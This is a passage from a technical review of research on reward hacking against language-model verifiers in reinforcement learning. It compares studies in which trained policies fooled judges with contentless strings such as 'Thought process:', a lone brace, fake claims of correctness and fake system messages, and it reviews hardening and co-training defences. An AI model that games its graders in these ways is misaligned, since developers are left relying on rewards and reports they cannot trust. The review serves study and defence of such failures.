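| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

On school arithmetic, the 72-billion-parameter judge went from accepting almost nine in ten contentless responses to accepting none, with the same weights and the same instruction to return NO for incomplete solutions.

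The result fits the self-solver hypothesis but does not prove it. The judge had to reply with one word, so it would have had to solve each problem without writing anything down. That is plausible for arithmetic but less so for competition problems, on which it still accepted 54.0%. Llama 3 8B accepted 82.0% on these problems, and a model of its size and generation could solve few of them.

A second explanation doesn't require the judge to solve the problem. When the response is empty, the only answer in the prompt is the reference answer, which directly follows the response field. The judge could treat the reference as the end of the solution and return YES because it fits the question. If the question is removed, the judge has nothing to match that answer against.

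Pairing the empty response with a plausible but wrong reference answer could separate the two explanations. A judge that solves the question itself would find that its answer doesn't match the reference and return NO, while a judge that mistakes the reference for the response would often still return YES. In training, self-solving becomes a bigger problem as judges get better at solving questions, whereas a clearer layout might be enough to fix confusion between the two fields.

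Removing the question from the prompt did little on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the larger judge still accepted half of the contentless responses. Neither explanation seems sufficient here. Developers most need a model as verifier for questions of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues advise caution about using the shorter prompt on them. They did not measure how many correct answers a judge would wrongly reject without the question, and they describe no training run with the shorter prompt.

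### Two measurements of the same model

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as well, with the 13 types of fake answer that they had tried on small verifiers. It accepted 1.2% of them on average, compared with 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Both teams used the same model and always took its most probable output. The tests differed in most other respects:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
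|---|---|---|
| What the judge was asked to return | YES or NO, no explanation | reasoning, then 1 or 0 |
| Question in the prompt | yes | no, in the prompt for untrained judges |
| Name of the field for the response | "Solution Process" | "Extracted Answer" |
| Position of the reference answer | after the response | before the response |
| Instruction about bad responses | NO if unclear or incomplete | 0 if nonsensical, in the prompt for untrained judges |
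| Responses tried | punctuation and openings of solutions | symbols, gibberish, claims of correctness, fake verdicts and others |
| Questions | five test sets | 471 problems from DeepscaleR |
| Accepted by Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 1.2% |

The choice of fake responses is part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues did not try openings such as "Thought process:", which caused the failure in the training run. They did try lone symbols, but their judge accepted only 0.4% of those, or two of 471. Their list of about half a dozen symbols includes the comma, so roughly 80 of the 471 trials should have used one. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the same model accepted a comma 61.6% of the time, averaged over the five sets. At that rate, Huang and colleagues' judge should have accepted about 50 commas.

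Nor is the difference in questions large enough. Zhao and colleagues' lowest rate for a comma on any of the mathematical sets was 46.2%.

Most of the remaining difference comes from leaving the question out of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, the model accepted a comma on 1.7% of the MATH problems and on none of the GSM8K or AIME problems. Its average acceptance rate for all ten contentless responses on the three mathematical sets was 0.9%, close to Huang and colleagues' 1.2%.

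It is unclear whether the second study left the question out. Huang and colleagues say they used the shorter prompt for untrained judges when they measured accuracy. For the fake answers, they write that they paired each with its problem and reference answer, but they don't specify the prompt. If the judge was given the question, it probably had their other prompt, which contains no warning about nonsense. The field names, the order and the written reasoning would then have to explain the gap. Written reasoning alone probably doesn't explain it, because Zhao and colleagues' judge still accepted 81.0% on MATH when it reasoned first and took a majority vote.

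The results also match less closely for the 7-billion-parameter model. It accepted lone symbols 8.3% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test. Without the question, Zhao and colleagues' version almost never accepted a comma or a full stop on mathematics, though it accepted a colon on 8.7% of the MATH problems. Some symbols in Huang and colleagues' list, such as braces and a dash, have mathematical meanings, and a smaller model might interpret them that way.

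### How the prompt changes the ranking by size

The two studies also disagree about which models are safer. Huang and colleagues' averages over the 13 types of fake answer, in percent, mostly fall as models grow:

| Size | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.2 | 12.3 | 23.7 |
| 7B | 3.7 | 8.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 2.2 | 1.6 | – |
| 32B | 2.6 | 1.8 | – |
| 72B | 1.2 | – | 12.0 |

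The 72-billion-parameter model is the safest in the first column, but in Zhao and colleagues' standard test it was more than five times as easy to fool as the 7-billion-parameter model. Even within their data, the ranking depends on whether the judge sees the question. On MATH, the larger model accepted 78.7% of contentless responses when it saw the question, against 22.1% for the smaller one. Without the question, the figures were 2.8% and 6.1%.

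Parameter count alone therefore doesn't predict how well a judge resists exploitation. Extra size seems to help when the prompt only asks for a comparison of two short strings, but when the prompt also supplies the question, a larger model has more ways to reach YES without reading the response. Replacing a small judge with a large one without changing the prompt could make the reward easier to exploit.

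Specialised training can also outweigh size. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which the Qwen team tuned for mathematics, accepted 12.0% of the fake answers, about twice the rate of the ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. A model's average rate can also hide a weakness to one type of fake answer. The 32-billion-parameter model accepted 16.6% of the responses that claimed to have checked the answer, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted none. The largest ordinary model had an average rate of 1.2% but accepted 10.0% of the texts posing as a system message.

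Neither study trained a policy against the 72-billion-parameter judge with the safer prompt, so whether the judge would have held is unknown. The low pass rates are encouraging for mathematics, since an empty response that passes 3% of the time earns less reward than an honest attempt on all but the hardest questions. But they cover only the fake responses that the researchers thought of, and a policy in training searches more widely.

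### Training against weaker and stronger judges

Fewer studies vary the strength of the judge and compare the resulting policies. Plesner and colleagues did so in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. The two figures in the previous section come from this study, where the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The correct reward in their task came from unit tests, which run a program and check its output. They also trained policies on deliberately corrupted test results.

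These other runs help to interpret the plateau with the smaller verifier, which lowered the policy's performance far more than reversing the rewards of 15% of whole groups did. The verifier's errors must have been more frequent than 15%, less evenly spread, or tied to something in the responses. The policy could have exploited them only in the last case, and the reported numbers are not enough to tell which case applies.

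A judge of about 30 billion parameters does not always hold. Li and colleagues' unhardened judge was also that size, and half of the runs against it on one dataset collapsed. The two studies used different tasks, policies and prompts, so their results do not contradict each other, but together they rule out a simple size threshold above which a judge holds.

The most detailed comparison of a weak and a strong judge comes from a different kind of reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. There is no reference answer to compare with. Each question instead has a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, such as a fact that a good answer should mention. The verifier decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. In their data all the weights are positive,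 so the reward is the share of the rubric's weight that the verifier credits:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits it and 0 if not.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose the verifiers by comparing several models with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on answers from an untrained policy. The last two columns give the share of all criteria that the model credited but the panel rejected.

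| Candidate verifier | Agreement, medicine (%) | Agreement, science (%) | Wrongly credited, medicine (%) | Wrongly credited, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |

Here too, a judge's size is a poor predictor of how well it performs. GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as a model from the same family six times its size, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly marked about a third of all criteria as met.

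The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, once in each subject. Both verifiers wrote an explanation for each criterion before the verdict. All other settings were identical. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so we can compare the two verifiers by accuracy on rubrics but not by parameter count.

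Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and asked the panel about the same responses. Let $N_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited, and $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

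If the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is stricter than a verifier's ordinary error rate because it covers only what the policy has recently learned to get credit for. It is also conservative, because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

With the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The training reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together.

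By the definitions used here, the weak verifier's runs plateaued. In medicine, the policy also declined on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score of 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The decline with GPT-4o-mini was much milder than the collapse to one repeated phrase.

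Two checks support the result. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a more capable policy neither avoided the problem nor made it visibly worse. They also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The weak verifier produced about seven times as many as the strong one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions. The most common error was crediting a criterion with several parts, such as a diagnosis and its justification, when the response contained only some of them.

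Each configuration ran only once, so nobody knows how much the outcomes vary by chance. The panel of language models agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, with a macro F1 of about 80, but that still leaves room for shared mistakes.

The bigger problem is that the finding may not carry over to verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. A rubric gives partial credit, so a policy can raise its reward gradually by adding relevant-sounding material that satisfies a loose reading of each criterion. A verifier with one verdict per response gives full credit or none, and the exploits found against such verifiers are short strings with no content. With a strong rubric verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 28%. This shows that the model reads criteria fairly well, but not how it would treat "Thought process:" when comparing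 it with a reference answer.

A better verifier also does not fix a rubric that measures quality poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions with the model it started from. Using the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults such as false claims. The strong verifier had mostly applied the rubric correctly, and the policy had learned what the rubric rewarded.

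## What the verifier was trained on

If a verifier's size does not predict whether it resists exploitation, its training data might. The argument is that developers train verifiers on real attempts, right or wrong, and that reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards responses that look nothing like real attempts, such as a lone brace. The verifier's training never covered such responses, so its verdicts on them are more or less accidental. If this is right, verifiers trained only on real attempts should be easy to fool, and adding nonsense labelled as wrong to their training data should make them harder to fool. The evidence for the second prediction is fairly good. The first is true of some verifiers and false of at least one.

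### How developers built the training sets

Huang and colleagues built the data for their fine-tuned verifier from 1,000 DeepscaleR questions. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each question eight times, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model they wanted to train then judged each answer eight times, giving up to 64,000 verdicts with written reasoning. They removed duplicates and verdicts that disagreed with GPT-4o, which left about 20,000. Training a model on a selection of its own outputs in this way is called rejection fine-tuning. Because they checked only the final verdict, a right verdict that followed poor reasoning could stay in the data.

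Yi Su and colleagues built a set of 160,000 examples to train Multi-sub RM, their 7-billion-parameter verifier. Each example has a question, a reference answer, a policy's response, and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier called VerifyRM on responses from 11 language models to questions from seven mathematics datasets. The Hugging Face rules and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, each judged about 65,000 responses, and the researchers kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases for which developers want a model. On VerifyBench, the rules recognised only 345 of 549 correct responses (63%), while Qwen3-4B recognised 99%, so many of the discarded responses were probably correct answers in a form that the rules could not parse.

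None of these three sets contains responses that the researchers wrote to fool a verifier. The premise is harder to check for xVerify, which Ding Chen and colleagues built to grade reasoning models on benchmarks, and for general-verifier. Huang and colleagues used both in training runs but do not say whether either one's training data included nonsense.

### Whether ordinary data leave a verifier exposed

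Huang and colleagues' verifier behaves as the argument predicts. Fine-tuning made it easier to fool, and the policy exploited it but not the model it was fine-tuned from. However, that difference could be due to chance, because it comes from single runs.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, repeated the comparison with several starting policies. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote nonsense on its own, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by known tricks such as a lone brace, "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They made three starting policies with different mixtures of tricks and trained each against several judges for 300 steps of 256 responses. They counted a run as exploited if accepted wrong responses of one type rose by at least five percentage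 points in two evaluations in a row.

On hard questions, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier, but only one exploited the untrained model. The fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of test problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the untrained model accepted them on 13% and 37%. The brace result also helps explain the original collapse, in which Huang and colleagues' policy settled on a lone opening brace. In their tests, the fine-tuned verifier accepted lone symbols of all kinds 29.5% of the time, so the brace works about twice as well as the average symbol.

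Both judges faced the same starting policies, so the difference must come from the judges. It may come from their prompts as well as their training data, because Lyu and colleagues ran each judge with its original prompt, and only the fine-tuned verifier's prompt includes the question. The experiment therefore makes chance a less likely explanation but does not separate the effects of the training data and the prompt.

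Huang and colleagues' verifier, trained only on DeepscaleR questions, failed soonest on the questions least like them. The training reward diverged from the oracle after about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, 400 on Skywork-OR1, which is also mathematics, and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the policy from the WebInstruct-Verified run scored 35.9, slightly below its 36.4 before training. The policy trained with rules alone scored 41.4, and the one trained with general-verifier as the second stage scored 45.0. General-verifier was working with familiar data, because the team that built it also built WebInstruct-Verified.

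Three runs in the expected order are suggestive at best, and other differences between the datasets could produce the same order. For example, the Hugging Face rules miss more than half of the correct answers in WebInstruct-Verified, so the second-stage model determines more of the rewards there than in mathematics.

Multi-sub RM is much harder to reconcile with the argument. Its training data contain only real attempts, labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge against which a policy collapsed to "Thought process:". In Zhao and colleagues' test with ten contentless responses, the labelling model accepted 66.8% and Multi-sub RM accepted 1.1%. The smaller model probably didn't inherit this weakness because the labelling model's mistakes on contentless responses never entered the training data.

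Fine-tuning on ordinary data even seems to have made Multi-sub RM harder to fool, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from, accepted 12.6%, though some of that drop may come from Multi-sub RM's different prompt. General-verifier, also trained on many subjects, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems, where Multi-sub RM never accepted it.

Ordinary training data thus made one verifier easier to fool and apparently made another harder to fool. The two training sets differ in size by a factor of eight, which may matter. Huang and colleagues' verifier was also trained to write an argument before its verdict, while Multi-sub RM was trained to give only the verdict.

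The premise about the policy also needs qualifying, because unusual responses may not all come from training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their policy before any fine-tuning, and only 19, about 1 in 9,200, matched any of 14 known types of trick. When they trained this policy against the fine-tuned verifier, it wrote five such responses in 76,800 and never exploited the weakness. Huang and colleagues' policy had written about 3.7 million responses when their verifier failed, which would include about 400 tricks at the same rate. Their policy was a different model and its true rate is unknown, but the comparison suggests that a few unusual responses are there from the start and training multiplies the ones that pass.

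### Adding responses with no content

Multi-sub RM still had a weakness on NaturalReasoning, the set of open-ended questions, where it accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and "Thought process:" 10.9%. Zhao and colleagues tried to remove it by adding examples to the training data:

1. They drew 20,000 examples at random from Su and colleagues' 160,000.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new step-by-step response to each question.
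3. They kept only the first sentence of each response. In one case, it states that the problem asks for the mode, median and average of some donations.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and made sure that none of them matched the ten contentless responses in their test.
5. They combined these with the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result. They call the two verifiers Master-RM.

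Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to the correct label. The correct label for a cut-off sentence is NO, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if the verifier puts a probability of 0.9 on YES, and 0.11 if it puts 0.9 on NO. One training example in nine is now a cut-off sentence, so the verifier is often trained to reject responses that begin well and then stop.

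Labelling every first sentence as wrong is slightly risky. A short question may get its answer in the first sentence, and the label would then be false. Such cases seem to have been rare or harmless, because the additional examples cost almost no accuracy:

| | Multi-sub RM (7B) | Master-RM-7B | Master-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentless responses accepted, five test sets (%) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
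| The same, NaturalReasoning only (%) | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Worst single case (%) | 11.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Agreement with humans (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) | 95.00 | 94.45 | 95.15 |
| Accuracy on its hard subset (%) | 82.50 | 84.40 | 86.80 |

Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM started from the same model and share most of their training data, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons in the literature. Nearly all of the improvement comes from NaturalReasoning. Multi-sub RM already accepted 0.1% or less on the other four test sets, leaving almost no room for the new examples to improve the result.

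The added examples were all English sentences, but they also taught the 7-billion-parameter verifier to reject a blank space, and its acceptance rate for one on NaturalReasoning fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. The 32-billion-parameter version generalised less well. It never accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which closely resembles the added examples, but it accepted a comma 5.1% of the time and the Spanish word for "solution" 5.4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not train a 32-billion-parameter verifier without the added examples, so the table doesn't show how much they helped at that size.

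All of these tests are offline and use ten responses chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, where a model claims to have checked its work, may also fool verifiers, but the examples they added contain only the beginnings of solutions. Lyu and colleagues did not include Master-RM among the seven judges they trained policies against. Its near-zero acceptance rates are therefore a good reason to try it as a reward, but weaker evidence than a training run in which it held up.

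### Hardening tested in training

Li and colleagues tested a different hardened verifier, a 30-billion-parameter judge, in training runs with ten seeds each on MATH and GSM8K. Hardening prevented every collapse by false positives in these runs. The protection may not be complete, because newly found strings still fooled a hardened version of another judge, Omni-Judge, 12.3% of the time.

An experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that hardening must cover more than one trick. They repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one type of response in both training and evaluation, leaving the judge unchanged. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different trick and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps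 later than in the original runs.

A developer who patches only the exploit that ended the last run should expect the same result. The fine-tuned verifier had several weaknesses that the policy could exploit, and closing one of them gained very little time. Additional training data could work better than a rule if the verifier generalises from it, as Master-RM-7B seems to have done with blank spaces. Lyu and colleagues' rule could not generalise, so their experiment does not show that hardening by training fails in the same way.

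Their policies had also practised all 14 tricks before reinforcement learning began, which makes switching easier. A policy that had never written the second-best trick would probably take longer to find it, and might not find it at all in a run of normal length.

### Verifiers that train alongside the policy

Hardening happens before training, so the developer must guess what the policy will write. Cooper, by Hong and colleagues, instead keeps updating the verifier as the policy changes. Each step begins with an ordinary GRPO update, in which the verifier, VerifyRM, scores the policy's responses. Cooper then trains VerifyRM on pairs of responses. For each question, it picks at random one response that the rules accept, as the correct example, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. If the rules accept the rewritten version, the model tries again.

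The update trains the verifier to score the correct response above the wrong one. With $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the two scores, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_+ - s_-)}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.31 when the correct response leads by 1. The method depends on the rules being right when they accept an answer. In Hong and colleagues' test on VerifyBench, 345 of the 360 responses that the rules accepted (96%) were correct.

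Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduces reward hacking and raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 0.54%. A gain this small is little evidence that the verifier resists hacking, and the way Cooper builds its training pairs gives some reason to doubt that it does. The wrong examples are complete solutions with a changed ending, so they resemble ordinary wrong answers. Cooper never trains the verifier on a lone brace or an opening with no solution after it, even if the policy has started to write them.

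Cooper also skips a question whenever no response in the group passes the rules, because it then cannot build a valid pair. Those are the hardest questions for the policy. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy exploited judges only on hard questions, where an accepted trick is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group. If the same is true with Cooper, the verifier gets the least training on the questions where the policy is most likely to exploit it. Adding the policy's rejected responses as wrong examples would address this, but the rules also reject some correct answers, which the verifier would then be trained to reject.

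One model can also serve as both policy and verifier, which avoids running a second model. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) tested this design on instruction following rather than answer checking. Each prompt came with a checklist of requirements, such as a length limit or a keyword, and the reward was the share of requirements the verifier judged to be met. A program can check these requirements exactly, so the researchers could measure the true result on IFEval, a benchmark of such prompts.

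When the same parameters wrote and judged the responses, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. The verifier had become more permissive, a failure that Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse. The reason is visible in the derivative of the expected reward. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ and $R_\theta(y)$ for the verifier's expected score, both of which depend on the shared parameters $\theta$:

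$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term makes well-scored responses more likely, as in any policy training. The second raises the scores of responses the model already writes, and would be zero if the verifier were a separate, frozen model. A shared model can therefore increase its reward without writing anything better.

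When a frozen copy of the starting model served as the verifier for 200 steps, the policy ended at 73.83, almost exactly where it began. The copy judged answers too poorly to improve the policy, but it did no measurable damage while its parameters stayed fixed. With the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B as a fixed verifier, the policy reached 84.00 in the same number of steps. The run with the frozen copy was half as long as the shared run, so the policy might have declined later.

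Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by training the shared model to judge correctly while it was also learning to write. They used gold examples, whose labels are already known, and replay examples, which are the policy's recent responses labeled by the verifier's votes. With eight votes on a requirement, six or more for yes make a positive example, three or fewer make a negative one, and examples with four or five are not used. A separate penalty makes the verifier less likely to vote yes on responses that failed at least one requirement.

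The best combination raised the IFEval score from 73.89 to 77.02 in 100 steps. A version with no replay examples and a heavier penalty reached only 74.77. These runs were a quarter as long as the one in which the unprotected model lost almost 19 points, so they show an early improvement but not that the verifier would hold over the longer run.

The safeguards also depend on the verifier casting at least one "no" vote. If a response containing a trigger got a "yes" in every vote on every requirement, it would count as a complete success, so the penalty would not apply and the replay data would store it as a correct example. Only the gold examples could then correct the verifier, and only if what it learned from them also applied to the trigger.

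## Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

A verifier's size and training data don't reliably predict whether it will hold. Another possible predictor is whether it writes out reasoning before its verdict. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that return the verdict directly, because they found that those that reason are easier to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found nearly the opposite. Every policy they trained against a direct-verdict judge ended up exploiting it, while policies trained against some reasoning judges kept improving, according to the model that graded them.

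### What counts as reasoning

A direct-verdict verifier writes only the verdict. Any general-purpose model can explain its steps before it answers if prompted to, without special training, though the explanation is usually short. Developers have trained other models, such as OpenAI's o1 and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to write long reasoning before every answer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, o1 had to reply YES or NO with no explanation, but it still reasoned first.

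Findings about verifiers prompted to reason step by step may not apply to verifiers trained to reason, and vice versa, because a prompt changes what a model writes, but training also changes its weights.

### Why written steps might help or hurt

A verifier that gives only a verdict must decide in one word whether the response contains a final answer, what that answer is and whether it matches the reference. Reasoning first may help because the verifier then has to state the final answer before comparing it. If the response is empty, the verifier should write that the answer is missing, and the verdict should then be NO.

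A verifier that reasons before its verdict can go wrong in two ways. It may solve the question itself instead of looking for an answer in the response, or it may find an answer that isn't there. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier wrote several paragraphs interpreting a lone brace as the number 0.3, and general-verifier invented final answers for solutions that broke off early. In both examples, the written reasoning supported the wrong verdict.

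Huang and colleagues argue against reasoning before the verdict because the verdict then depends on text the verifier has just written, which the policy's response can influence. If the response begins "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", the verifier may repeat the claim in its reasoning and then accept the answer. A direct-verdict verifier writes no reasoning, so the policy has fewer ways to influence it. Huang and colleagues also argue that training on verdicts alone teaches a verifier to ignore style, whereas training on whole explanations lets it pick up incidental patterns that deceptive text can trigger.

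Giving a response fewer ways to influence a verifier doesn't necessarily make the verifier harder to fool, because a direct verdict still depends on the response. The 72-billion-parameter judge that accepted "Thought Process:" throughout a collapsed run had to reply with one word. The evidence for training verifiers on verdicts alone is mixed. xVerify and Multi-sub RM support the approach, since they return only a verdict and reject nearly all contentless responses. But Liu and colleagues' direct-verdict judges, which also learned only to give a score, did not hold.

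### Step-by-step prompts and a vote of five

Zhao and colleagues tested a step-by-step prompt on fixed responses, not in training. They had the judge explain its comparison and then write YES or NO on a new line, ran it five times on each case, and took the majority verdict. The table gives the average percentage of the ten contentless responses that each judge accepted, first with a direct verdict and then with reasoning and voting.

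| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
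| Average | 66.8 → 50.9 | 12.6 → 40.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

Three of the four judges became harder to fool on average when they reasoned before the verdict, though all three still accepted at least four in ten contentless responses. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been by far the hardest to fool, accepted more than three times as many as it had without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject, and they advise caution.

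The design cannot separate reasoning from voting, because both changed at once. So did the temperature, a setting for how much randomness the judge uses, which rose from 0 to 0.2. Voting and temperature alone would probably have changed little for a judge that replies with one word. Suppose the judge gives YES a probability of 0.6. A temperature of 0.2 raises each option's probability to the fifth power and rescales, so the judge returns YES with probability

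$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 0.88$$

and a majority of five such verdicts is YES about 99% of the time. At a temperature of 0 it is always YES. Most of the change therefore probably came from the reasoning, but the vote may have exaggerated it. If a judge accepts a response in 60% of its reasoned attempts, a majority of five accepts it 68% of the time, and if it accepts 40%, the majority accepts 32%.

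With reasoning, all four judges accepted contentless responses most often on school arithmetic, less often on MATH and least often on competition problems. Without it, only Qwen2.5-72B had that order. The judges may be using their written steps to solve the problem themselves. They would then reach the reference answer on most easy questions and few hard ones, and return YES because their own answer matched the reference. Zhao and colleagues proposed self-solving to explain why their largest direct-verdict judges were easy to fool, and it is more plausible when a judge has room to write out a solution. But self-solving does not explain every result. Qwen2.5-72B can presumably answer many of the Multi-subject RLVR questions, yet with reasoning it accepted only 5.3% of the contentless responses there.

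If the judge solves the questions itself, a response with no content passes about as often as the judge can find the answer. A policy weaker than its judge would get more reward by writing nothing than by trying to answer, and developers often choose a judge stronger than the policy. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt might prevent this, as it did for direct verdicts in mathematics, but Zhao and colleagues report no test that combines that prompt with written reasoning.

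### Models trained to reason at length

The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o looks more favourable to reasoning. With the same prompt, o1 accepted 6.0% of the contentless responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. The difference was largest on NaturalReasoning (4.8% against 20.2%), followed by MATH (6.3% against 17.5%). On school arithmetic it was small (17.6% against 21.5%), and o1 accepted "Thought process:" more often than GPT-4o did there (34.0% against 21.1%). The highest rate at which o1 accepted any response was 37.3%, still high enough for a policy to exploit on hard questions. The two models also differ in many other ways, including their training data, so the comparison shows little about how much reasoning contributed.

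All the untrained judges that Huang and colleagues tested on 13 types of fake answer wrote an explanation, so the results allow a comparison between short and long reasoning. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models write short explanations, and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write long ones. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the long-reasoning models accepted about twice as many fakes as the ordinary models, but at 14 and 32 billion they accepted slightly fewer. The differences were larger in both directions for fakes that claimed to have checked the answer. At 7 billion parameters, the long-reasoning model accepted 42.9% of these and the ordinary model 7.6%. At 32 billion, the long-reasoning model accepted 0.2% and the ordinary model 16.6%.

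Short reasoning is not safer in itself. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models, which also write short explanations, accepted two to three times as many fakes as the long-reasoning models of the same sizes. The amount of reasoning seems to matter less than which model does it.

### Training against judges that do and do not reason

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge in training, under more controlled conditions than the tests above. They used a strong reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. It scored responses from 0 to 9, mainly for how well they carried out the user's instruction. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges built from Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold judge score each policy's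 responses to 1,000 new prompts.

The prompts are open-ended requests, such as for an essay or advice, and have no reference answers, so the results may not carry over to matching an answer to a reference.

The direct-verdict judges, of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned only to output the score. The reasoning judges, of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, learned in two stages. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a method called distillation. Then they trained with GRPO on the reward

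$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

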